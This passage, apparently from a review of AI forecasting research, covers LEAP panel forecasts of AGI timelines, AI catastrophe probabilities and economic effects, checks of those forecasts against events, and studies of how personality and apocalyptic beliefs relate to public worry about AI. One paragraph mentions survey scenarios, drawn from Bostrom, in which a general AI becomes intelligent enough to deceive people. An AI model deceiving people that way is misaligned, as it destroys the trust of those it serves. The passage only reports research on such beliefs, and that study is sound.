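LEAP repeated one of its first questions in the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("century"), agriculture is at level 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans is at level 10 ("epoch"). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times:

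| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 in about nine months. In the first wave, superforecasters most often rated "technology of the decade" as the most likely level. By the eighth wave, they most often chose "technology of the century", which 43% rated most likely. Most individuals changed their forecasts only a little. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one.

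Superforecasters also gave slightly earlier dates than experts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question defined it as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happened, their median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

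Those dates assume AGI arrives this century, so they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't. For a typical expert, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, between the experts' median year of 2050 and their 75% year of 2065. Linear interpolation gives about 2057.

The order of the groups had reversed since the 2022 tournament, when the median year for an advanced AI system was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The two studies had different participants and defined the system differently, so this doesn't show that the same people moved their dates by 13 years. But the change on the impact scale came from the same people, which is hard to reconcile with superforecasters having a fixed tendency to give low numbers for AI.

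They might still have a fixed way of forecasting. Someone who extends recent trends would have predicted slow progress in 2022 and faster progress in 2026 without changing method. The LEAP results can't show whether this happened, because the panel doesn't measure thinking style.

Superforecasters may also have moved towards the experts because they saw the experts' forecasts. The institute published the first results in November 2025, and participants could compare their answers with everyone else's. Its summary of the eighth wave includes no margin of error for the changes, so the difference between +0.39 and +0.20 could be partly due to chance.

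Nor does agreement on timelines imply agreement on danger, as the two camps in the 2023 project showed.

### Criticism of the questions

For the AGI question, respondents estimate the probability that a majority of panelists will agree on something. An earlier LEAP question was more confusing. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and respondents estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the first version of the white paper reported as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

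Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster is sure that AI will end up halfway between moderate and rapid, so half the panel will choose rapid. Another thinks the panel is equally likely to vote unanimously for slow or unanimously for rapid. Both should answer 50% for rapid, even though only the first is certain about what will happen.

The critics also objected to descriptions of the result that left out the words "most closely". A world can resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two without containing everything in it. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording in November 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

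The mistake doesn't affect comparisons between professions, because everyone answered the same question. But it weakens Murphy and colleagues' comparison of the 23% with AI company leaders' predictions of human-level AI within a few years.

In the fifth wave, the panel forecast when AI would beat a benchmark based on superforecasters' accuracy. The superforecasters gave the earliest median year, 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on this kind of progress. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Many superforecasters who expected an early date had also written that the benchmark would be easy to beat, for reasons that had little to do with judgement. For instance, it includes many questions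 on weather, sport and finance, and so many AI systems take the test that one might pass by luck.

Good Judgment's objection is fair, though the company has a commercial interest in the value of human forecasters. If someone thinks a test is easy, their early date for AI beating it is weak evidence that they expect powerful AI soon.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included a question about AI catastrophe, defined almost as in the 2022 tournament as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, with AI as the direct cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' medians under slow and rapid progress, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports their overall medians.

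| AI catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | Overall | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The overall estimate of 5% by 2100 lies between the 2022 tournament's medians of 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Many of the 2022 experts were AI specialists with a prior interest in existential risk, while LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers. The difference between 12% and 5% may therefore reflect who was recruited. But the two estimates were also made four years apart, and the tournament's participants had debated the subject for months.

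In September 2026, the institute also asked four leading AI models for forecasts. Their median was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, between two and three times the LEAP experts' figures. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The ninth wave's summary gives median estimates of catastrophe for the experts as a whole and no figure for superforecasters. It doesn't break the experts' estimates down by field, so it can't show whether economists and computer scientists, who mostly agree about progress, disagree about catastrophe.

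In the conditional forecasts, the experts thought catastrophe was five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress, whether by 2050 or by 2100. For 2100, they put the risk at 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress. But few people are certain of either. If these were the only two possibilities, a forecaster who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. One who gave it a 30% chance would put the risk at 4.4%, which is only 1.6 times as high. The experts' median for catastrophe in the 2022 tournament was 5.6 times the superforecasters', so a disagreement of this size about timelines would explain only a small part of that gap.

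The ninth wave also included a question about smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median probability of such a disaster by 2050 was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Superforecasters who doubt that AI will kill a tenth of humanity may still expect it to do serious harm, as the skeptics in the 2023 project did.

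The public's answers also show that people's worry about AI is a poor guide to the probability they give for disaster. The public gave a much lower chance of a major AI disaster than experts did, but was less hopeful about AI in general. In the eighth wave, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

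The same panel thought faster progress would make both a catastrophe and much longer lives more likely, so expecting rapid progress doesn't make someone an optimist or a pessimist either. The panel forecast AI's benefits in the tenth wave, which the institute summarised in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress was rapid and 85 if it was slow.

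### Economists and the effects of capable AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's other project, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

Respondents considered three scenarios for 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete coding tasks that would take a person five days and can run research laboratories with some supervision. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms everyone at many tasks and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do almost all household and industrial jobs faster than people.

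The groups nearly agreed about the pace of progress. Economists gave a 61% chance that either the moderate or the rapid scenario would best match 2030, and a 14% chance that the rapid scenario would. For the two scenarios combined, AI specialists gave 62%, the public 59% and superforecasters 55%.

Economists did not think such capable AI would transform growth. Their median forecast was that the US economy would grow by 2.5% a year in 2050, or 3.5% if AI progressed rapidly. The extra percentage point would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050, but the US has grown that fast before, most recently averaging 3.5% over the decade from 1992 to 2001. They expected larger effects on work and wealth. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, and the richest tenth of the population would end up with 80% of national wealth.

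The economists who expected modest growth often wrote that new technologies take decades to raise productivity. Factories, for example, needed years to reorganise around electric power. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population or trade wars to offset some of the gains. A few mentioned the risk that rapid progress would lead to social collapse or human extinction.

The study's main finding is that disagreement is more about the effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it will arrive. The economists' own uncertainty fits this. Their 80% range for annual growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.3 percentage points. Uncertainty about whether that scenario will happen adds much less. If growth is 3.5% in the rapid scenario, which has a 14% probability, and averages 2.5% overall, it must average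 about 2.34% in the other scenarios. The standard deviation due to the scenario alone is then √(0.14 × 0.86) × (3.5 − 2.34) ≈ 0.4 points, so an economist who knew how fast AI would progress would still be very unsure about growth.

Economists may be more cautious than other experts about AI's effect on economic growth. LEAP's mixed panel expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, compared with the economists' forecast of 3.5%. But the LEAP survey took place several months later and covered more countries, so profession is only one possible reason for the difference.

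The economists differ much more from people worried about AI catastrophe. The concerned group in the 2023 project gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The economists' range implies about a 10% chance that US growth would exceed 7% in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. Someone who thinks institutions and physical limits will slow AI's effects on the economy may expect them to slow a catastrophe too. The economists' published forecasts don't test this, because the study did not include a question about the probability of a catastrophe.

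### Forecasts and events

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked many of LEAP's forecasts against events and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. The table combines these results with the institute's figures.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
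| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Experts: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution in September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

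The programming result is less impressive than it looks. The AI system solved five problems from a set of only 15, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Even so, the experts had expected AI to take five years to reach that score.

The mathematics forecast is usually reported as a 60% chance by 2040, which understates the experts' error. AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came out more than a year before the question's first date, the end of 2027. The median expert had given only a 10% chance of a solution by that date. Even Todd, a LEAP panelist who had argued in 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, had given it 7%.

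Several experts gave low estimates mainly because the prize's rules require at least two years between publication of a solution and any award. They thought the question was very unlikely to resolve by 2027 or 2030, however good AI became. Others underestimated AI, believing that current systems could not produce the new ideas such problems require.

All the professions, the superforecasters and the public had given similar answers to the mathematics question, so the outcome doesn't show that any group was more accurate than the others. Todd cites an AI Impacts survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers were even further off, giving a median date of about 2054 for a comparable achievement.

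Todd concludes that, overall, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had also given lower probabilities than experts to the results AI later achieved. But most of these comparisons reflect the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one test than to several.

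Superforecasters have since done better on at least one question. The testing organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In the eighth wave, the panel forecast when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

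All three now look too late. On 8 May 2026, METR reported that a model had reached an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings, or about five months, so models would have reached 8 hours in October 2026. This assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as METR's headline figure, which is for tasks that AI completes half the time. By that easier standard, public models had reached up to 27 hours by November.

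The superforecasters' early date for AI beating their benchmark also seems to have been too late. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model matched superforecasters on that benchmark in July 2026, well before their median forecast of 2028.

Some other forecasters did better on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. People who choose to answer such a survey probably follow AI closely, so their accuracy on benchmarks could reflect knowledge, an expectation of fast progress that happened to be right, or both.

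Economic forecasts have held up better. Todd notes that AI has so far had no large effect on overall growth or employment, as most forecasters expected. This fits the economists' view that technology spreads slowly, but it also fits the view that the main effects will begin only after AI can do nearly every job.

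## Personality and end-of-world beliefs in the general public

The expert panels recorded people's professions and forecasts but not their personalities, so the guesses about experts' personalities in the 2023 project remain untested. But psychologists have given personality tests to members of the public and asked for their views on AI. Most of these studies measured worry or general attitudes, so they are indirect evidence about estimates of AI catastrophe.

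### Personality traits

For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US residents in June 2023. Participants rated their agreement with statements, such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", instead of estimating probabilities. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most people disagreed with statements of this kind. Half the participants, chosen at random, talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering. The personality test had only two items for each of the Big Five traits.

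People with higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, as did people who were less lonely, more socially confident or more familiar with technology. The abstract gives no effect sizes. With 402 people, a correlation of 0.10 would be statistically significant, even though it would account for only 1% of the variation in views. The traits' effects also can't simply be added together, because the traits overlap. Anxious people, for example, are often lonelier.

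In *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2026), Dolan reports that neuroticism was also associated with less favourable views of AI among 281 people surveyed in Britain and 281 in the Gulf states. Associations with other traits differed by culture. Agreeableness predicted favourable views among the British participants, while extraversion and conscientiousness did so among the Arab participants.

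The variables in that survey explained 31% of the variation in British answers and 47% in Arab answers, far more than most studies of AI attitudes find. But these variables included people's ratings of their own skill with AI, and the outcome was how much they said AI contributed to their well-being. Someone who enjoys using AI is likely to rate both highly. In *Personality Traits vs. AI Attitudes, Ethics, and Well-Being*, a related survey of 639 British and Arab participants, Rahman, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2026) found that personality had only a modest influence, which also depended on how much the AI did by itself and how critical its task was.

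A survey of 253 Chinese medical students, *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, seems to contradict the American result. Neuroticism had a correlation of −0.26 with negative attitudes to AI, so more neurotic students apparently disliked AI less. Agreeableness correlated positively with both positive attitudes (0.19) and negative ones (0.33).

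The scoring may explain this, because some questionnaires reverse their negative items so that a higher score means a more forgiving view of AI. If the students' questionnaire did so, agreeable students were more favourable on both scales and neurotic students were less forgiving, as in the United States.

In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) measured how much people in Serbia and Germany saw ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. Their six-trait personality test resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility and replaces neuroticism with a similar trait, emotionality.

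In the first sample, of 472 Serbs, a woman who was one standard deviation more extraverted than another scored 0.17 standard deviations lower on the danger scale, other things being equal. Among men, the link was not significant. In a second study, of 117 Serbs and 112 Germans, no personality trait directly predicted the danger scores. But more emotional Serbs had more negative attitudes to AI in general (a standardised coefficient of 0.32), and people with those attitudes were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger (0.56). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of 0.18, but the first coefficient was barely significant. After seeing the data, the researchers also dropped non-significant links from their models, which tends to make the remaining ones look more convincing than they are.

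Measurement error could have hidden stronger links. The personality test had only four items per trait. In the first sample, the traits' reliabilities were as low as 0.29, and the danger scale's was 0.68. At those values, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.30 × √(0.29 × 0.68) ≈ 0.13. Jovančević and colleagues argue that this index of reliability is unsuited to such short scales, and that the items correlated well enough with one another.

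One group of psychologists asked 325 people how plausible and how probable they found scenarios from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book in which a general AI becomes intelligent enough to deceive people. Participants also rated the risks of narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and took a test of the Dark Triad, which consists of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness).

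Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted perceived risk from narrow AI even after controlling for the Big Five. Among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, the dark traits were also associated with perceived risk from general AI. The abstract doesn't give the size or direction of either link. The second link is more interesting because those participants are closer to AI experts than the average person is, but results from part of a sample are more likely to be due to chance. The probability that an AI will deceive people is also different from the probability that it will kill them.

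*How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that almost every paper that used a Big Five test found at least one trait associated with people's perceptions of AI, such as how useful or easy to use they thought it was. However, some of these associations could be due to chance. A study that tests five traits against three outcomes makes 15 comparisons. If none of the traits mattered and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would still be 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%. An association is more convincing if it recurs in the same direction across studies. Neuroticism comes closest to this, while the evidence on extraversion is mixed.

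### Predicting one person's concern

The website Clearer Thinking examined whether people's backgrounds predict their concern about AI. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"), as Travis M. reports in *What's scaring people about AI*. The study used a regression model to predict each person's average rating from 12 characteristics, including age, gender, education, politics, income, spirituality and self-rated knowledge of AI. It did not include a personality test.

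The model explained 8% of the variation. The multiple correlation, which is the correlation between the model's predictions and people's actual scores, is the square root of this figure, √0.08 ≈ 0.28.

To see how little this helps in predicting one person's concern, suppose someone has to guess a stranger's score. Without the model, the best guess is the average, and the typical error is one standard deviation. With the model, the typical error is √(1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.96 standard deviations, only 4% smaller. If the task is just to say whether the stranger is more or less concerned than the median person, a coin toss is right 50% of the time. For normally distributed scores, the model would be right about 59% of the time:

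1/2 + arcsin(0.28) / π ≈ 0.59

Even the 8% is probably an overestimate, because twelve characteristics unrelated to concern would explain about 3% of the variation in concern by chance in a sample of this size. If the 8% doesn't already allow for this, the usual correction reduces it to about 5%, or a multiple correlation of 0.23.

Women and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned. Political views and knowledge of AI made no significant difference to overall concern, although only ten participants called themselves experts.

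Participants read that superintelligence, the item closest to AI catastrophe, could mean the end of all life on earth. It still ranked only 13th out of 16 items, behind misinformation, scams and job losses. Spirituality correlated with concern about superintelligence at 0.20, accounting for 4% of the variation.

In a survey of 159 Americans, background was also a poor predictor of fear of the technological singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) measured this fear with seven statements. Its correlations with age, education, religiosity, political orientation and programming skills ranged from −0.04 to 0.15, and none were significant. Gender predicted fear somewhat better. Among all possible pairs of one woman and one man from the sample,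 the woman was more fearful in about 63%, counting ties as half.

### Thinking style

A literature search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that compared the public's scores for actively open-minded thinking or cognitive reflection with their estimates of AI risk. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) measured both traits, using Stanovich and Toplak's 13-item scale of open-mindedness and four cognitive reflection puzzles, along with an 18-item scale of need for cognition. But the team compared the results with how critically people use AI, for example whether they check its answers. Adding a question about the probability of catastrophe to a survey like this would take each participant less than a minute.

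Jovančević and colleagues tested whether one thinking style, need for closure, was linked to the belief that ChatGPT endangers humanity. They found no significant direct link in either country. This is the closest to a direct test of cognitive style in the general public, but it is a weak one. The five-item need-for-closure scale had a reliability of 0.53 in the larger Serbian sample. Even among the roughly 340 women, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation between measured scores was 0.15 or more. After correction for measurement error in both scales, this corresponds to a true correlation of 0.15 / √(0.53 × 0.68) ≈ 0.25.

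*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* introduces and measures a proposed bias called AI pessimism aversion, an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its dangers. Among 543 people, scores on this trait overlapped strongly with answers to simple questions about whether they viewed AI positively or negatively, so it is hard to tell the supposed bias from ordinary optimism. Calling someone's optimism excessive also requires knowing how dangerous AI is, which is what the forecasters disagree about.

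### Expecting the end of the world

Worldview may matter more than personality. In *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), Matthew Billet and three other psychologists studied people's beliefs about how the world will end. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then gave it to 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people.

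The questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief. The table combines results from Petrova (2026), *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and two university announcements: UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*.

| Dimension | What it measures | How high scorers responded to global risks |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw the risks as more severe and supported more extreme action |
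| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | Saw the risks as more severe and supported more extreme action |
| Divine cause | Whether a supernatural force will bring it about | Gave less support to extreme preventive action |
| Personal control | How much influence the respondent has over it | Accepted more drastic government and economic measures |
| Emotional valence | Whether it will ultimately be good or bad | If they thought it would be good, tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action |

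Extreme action included spending a huge part of the national budget on the problem and declaring martial law. The last result puzzled the team because one might expect people who look forward to the end of the world to let it happen.

Only part of this evidence concerns technology. The team randomly assigned each participant to answer questions about one of five kinds of risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). About 280 people must have answered about technological risks, and the examples for that category included disinformation as well as AI. The accounts of the study give the links for all five categories together. The closest thing to a separate result for AI is Billet's statement in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime tend to see dangers such as climate change, pandemics or AI as more severe and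 want costly action against them.

With 280 people, the team would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.17 or more within the technology group, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. Billet's examples of the result for divine causes concern climate change, so it would be a guess to say that people who expect a divine apocalypse are less willing to regulate AI.

These beliefs predicted people's responses even after the team accounted for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories, so an anxious temperament can't explain all of the link. In the 2022 tournament, people worried about AI also gave higher odds of other disasters. One explanation for that result also involves beliefs about the world, namely that these people thought it was more fragile.

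But the survey can't show which belief came first. Someone who already expects AI to destroy humanity soon would say that the end is near and that humans will cause it. For that person, the questionnaire on end-of-world beliefs and the questions about technological risk would measure almost the same belief.

The random assignment makes it possible to check this. If many of the answers came from fear of AI, end-of-world beliefs should predict reactions to technological risks much better than reactions to economic ones. If people were instead expressing a general sense that the world is fragile, the links should be about equally strong for all five categories.

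Nearly a third of the American participants said the world would end within their lifetime, but they did not necessarily all expect human extinction. Billet told DW that some people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes into a utopia, or the destruction of the planet by something like a comet. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were more likely than others to expect a divine cause and to see the end as a step towards something better, and a belief that the righteous will survive is not a prediction of existential catastrophe.

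### Estimates of human extinction

People give very different answers when asked specifically about human extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability that humanity would die out from any cause, either this century or within the next 100 years. The median was 5% in both American samples (185 people in July 2022 and 251 in March 2024) and 15% among 143 Chinese participants in February 2023, but the difference between the two countries was not statistically significant.

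The American median is close to the 6% that the 2022 tournament's experts gave for extinction from any cause by 2100. But the averages in the two American surveys were 20% and 15%, because a minority gave very high answers. Answers also depend heavily on the form of the question. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less for human extinction.

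People's priorities were just as sensitive to wording. When the question mentioned no other problems, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Another group ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues also ran two experiments, in January and March 2023, to test whether people base their priorities on probabilities. In the first, half the participants considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million and said how likely it would have to be before it became society's top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk to all humanity. In the second, half the participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Both experiments measured priorities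 on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise other issues) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction).

| Experiment | Measure | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| City comparison (1,000 people) | Median probability at which extinction should be the top priority | 20% | 9.5% |
| City comparison | Average priority given to extinction | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Training (568 people) | Median estimate of extinction this century | 12% | 5% |
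| Training | Median probability at which extinction should be the top priority | 22% | 20% |
| Training | Average priority given to extinction | −0.68 | −0.69 |

Neither treatment significantly changed people's priorities, even though the training more than halved the median estimated probability of extinction. A study that measured only priorities would have missed this effect. This is a problem for the personality studies, nearly all of which measured attitudes or worry, because a trait could be linked to worry but not to people's probability estimates, or to the estimates but not to worry.

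The training experiment also provides rare evidence that changing how people reason can change their estimates of extinction. Participants were randomly assigned to the training, so prior differences in personality or opinion are unlikely to explain the result. But the experiment doesn't show that careful thinkers give lower estimates. One of the practice examples was an unlikely volcanic eruption, which may have made small numbers seem more natural. The training also taught a particular method that an open-minded person might not use.

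Coleman and colleagues did not test personality or thinking style. They also asked about extinction from any cause, so someone who answered 5% might have been thinking mostly of nuclear war.

### From the public to forecasters

Even a reliable link between a trait and the public's attitudes might not hold for professional forecasts of AI catastrophe. One reason is that "AI" can mean very different things. The survey Dolan describes did not tell participants what kind of AI to think about, so one person might have pictured a medical tool and another a system for screening job applicants. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament, by contrast, forecast whether a defined event would happen by a set date.

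General attitudes to AI only weakly predict fear of its most extreme consequences. Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of −0.30 between how favourably people viewed AI and how much they feared the singularity, so each accounted for 9% of the variation in the other. Suppose neuroticism has a correlation of −0.26 with favourable attitudes, as it did among the Chinese medical students when their scores are reversed. If neuroticism affected fear of the singularity only through those attitudes, its correlation with that fear would be −0.26 × −0.30 ≈ 0.08, accounting for less than 1% of the variation. Its correlation with people's probability estimates would probably be weaker still.

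Forecasters and experts also vary less than the public on some traits. The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, for example, scored high on open-mindedness on average. Less variation in a trait weakens its correlation with other measures, even if the trait affects everyone in the same way.

Suppose open-mindedness correlates at 0.30 with the public's estimates of AI risk, and forecasters' open-mindedness scores vary half as much as the public's. Both figures are invented for illustration.

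1. Set the variance of the public's estimates at 1. Open-mindedness accounts for 0.30² = 0.09 of it, and everything else accounts for 0.91.
2. Among forecasters, one extra point of open-mindedness still goes with the same change in the estimate. But their scores have half the standard deviation, so open-mindedness now contributes only 0.09 × 0.5² = 0.0225.
3. If everything else still contributes 0.91, the total variance is 0.9325.
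4. Open-mindedness therefore accounts for 0.0225 / 0.9325 = 2.4% of the variation, and the correlation is √0.024 ≈ 0.155.

The correlation has roughly halved, and the share of variation it explains has fallen from 9% to 2.4%. Researchers would need about 85 members of the public to have an 80% chance of detecting the original correlation, but about 325 forecasters to have the same chance of detecting the smaller one. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants.

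The third step may not hold. Members of the public sometimes misunderstand a question or pick a number almost at random, and forecasters probably do so less often. If the variance from everything else fell from 0.91 to 0.40, open-mindedness would account for 0.0225 / 0.4225 = 5.3% of the variation among forecasters, a correlation of 0.23. But experts also have detailed theories about AI that most people lack, and differences between those theories could add variance.

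Forecasters also may not have a narrow range of scores on every trait. Forecasting tournaments may attract open-minded people without attracting unusually calm or anxious people, and in that case range restriction would not shrink a correlation with neuroticism. If forecasters and the public took the same personality test, researchers could compare how much each trait varies in the two groups and correct the correlations for the difference.

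## The reasons optimists and pessimists give

If optimists and pessimists about AI think differently, the difference might show in their arguments as well as in their answers to questionnaires. In *Why They Disagree*, published in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, the management researchers Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak compared arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, which features two- to three-hour interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures.

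The study classed guests' conclusions as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic and did not collect probabilities, so it is indirect evidence about estimates of AI catastrophe.

### How the method works

Large language models did most of the work. At most steps, two models worked separately, then a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

1. The models summarised what each guest had said about AI.
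2. From each summary, they extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises supporting each one. They added any premise that the guest had left unstated but that the argument needed.
3. They labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value judgement.
4. They sorted the conclusions by topic and by attitude.
5. Within a topic, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and asked whether one person could hold both. If not, the pair counted as a disagreement.
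6. For each disagreement, they looked for premises that conflicted.
7. They asked whether each conflict would disappear if the speakers settled another one. If it wouldn't, they counted it as a root of the disagreement. A pair could have several roots.

The revised study has 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, of which 209 concern existential risk. Of those, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one gives 9,182 pairs, excluding those in which both conclusions came from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs (82%) as disagreeing. On employment, they classified only 37% that way, because many optimists and pessimists about jobs were making compatible points.

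Two doctoral students checked the second step by comparing 200 of the extracted arguments with the 30 summaries they came from. Both accepted 196 without reservation. They had minor reservations about the other four and found nothing invented. But models had written the summaries too, so this check could not catch mistakes in them.

The students did not check the models' search for conflicts and roots. The main evidence that this search is reliable is that the two models tended to agree. On existential risk, they found the same conflict 74% of the time, and they gave these shared conflicts the same type 85% of the time. Both models could still be wrong, especially if they learned from similar text.

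### Where the disagreements start

The table covers the 7,477 disagreements on existential risk in which the models found a conflict. If roots were a random selection of premises, the two columns would be about equal.

| Type | Example from a guest's argument | Share of premises | Share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | Making AI more useful also makes it more controllable | 29% | 40% |
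| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 11% | 26% |
| Fact | No complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 39% | 19% |
| Value judgement | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 17% | 11% |
| Definition | Claims that nobody can test are not science | 5% | 4% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up 66% of the roots but only 39% of the premises. The thousands of pairs come from 193 conclusions, so they are far from independent. The team therefore resampled conclusions instead of pairs, and found an excess of causal roots of 11.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.9.

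A bias in the models could have produced some of that excess. The first version of the study cites earlier research in which language models attributed too many conflicts to causal beliefs. But the models can at least identify disputes over values, since value judgements made up 30% of the roots when the topic was AI and human relationships.

The method may also produce some of the agreement on values. In the first version, guests left more than 90% of the moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. For Roman Yampolskiy, the models supplied the premise that the destruction of humanity is bad, and they would presumably do the same for almost anyone.

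Some guests did seem to differ over values. Four argued for optimism on the grounds that machines could carry life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died out. Six pessimists warned that AI would become a successor species and leave humans marginal or obsolete. Two people who expect much the same future can therefore be an optimist and a pessimist, and an optimist of this kind might give a high probability of human extinction.

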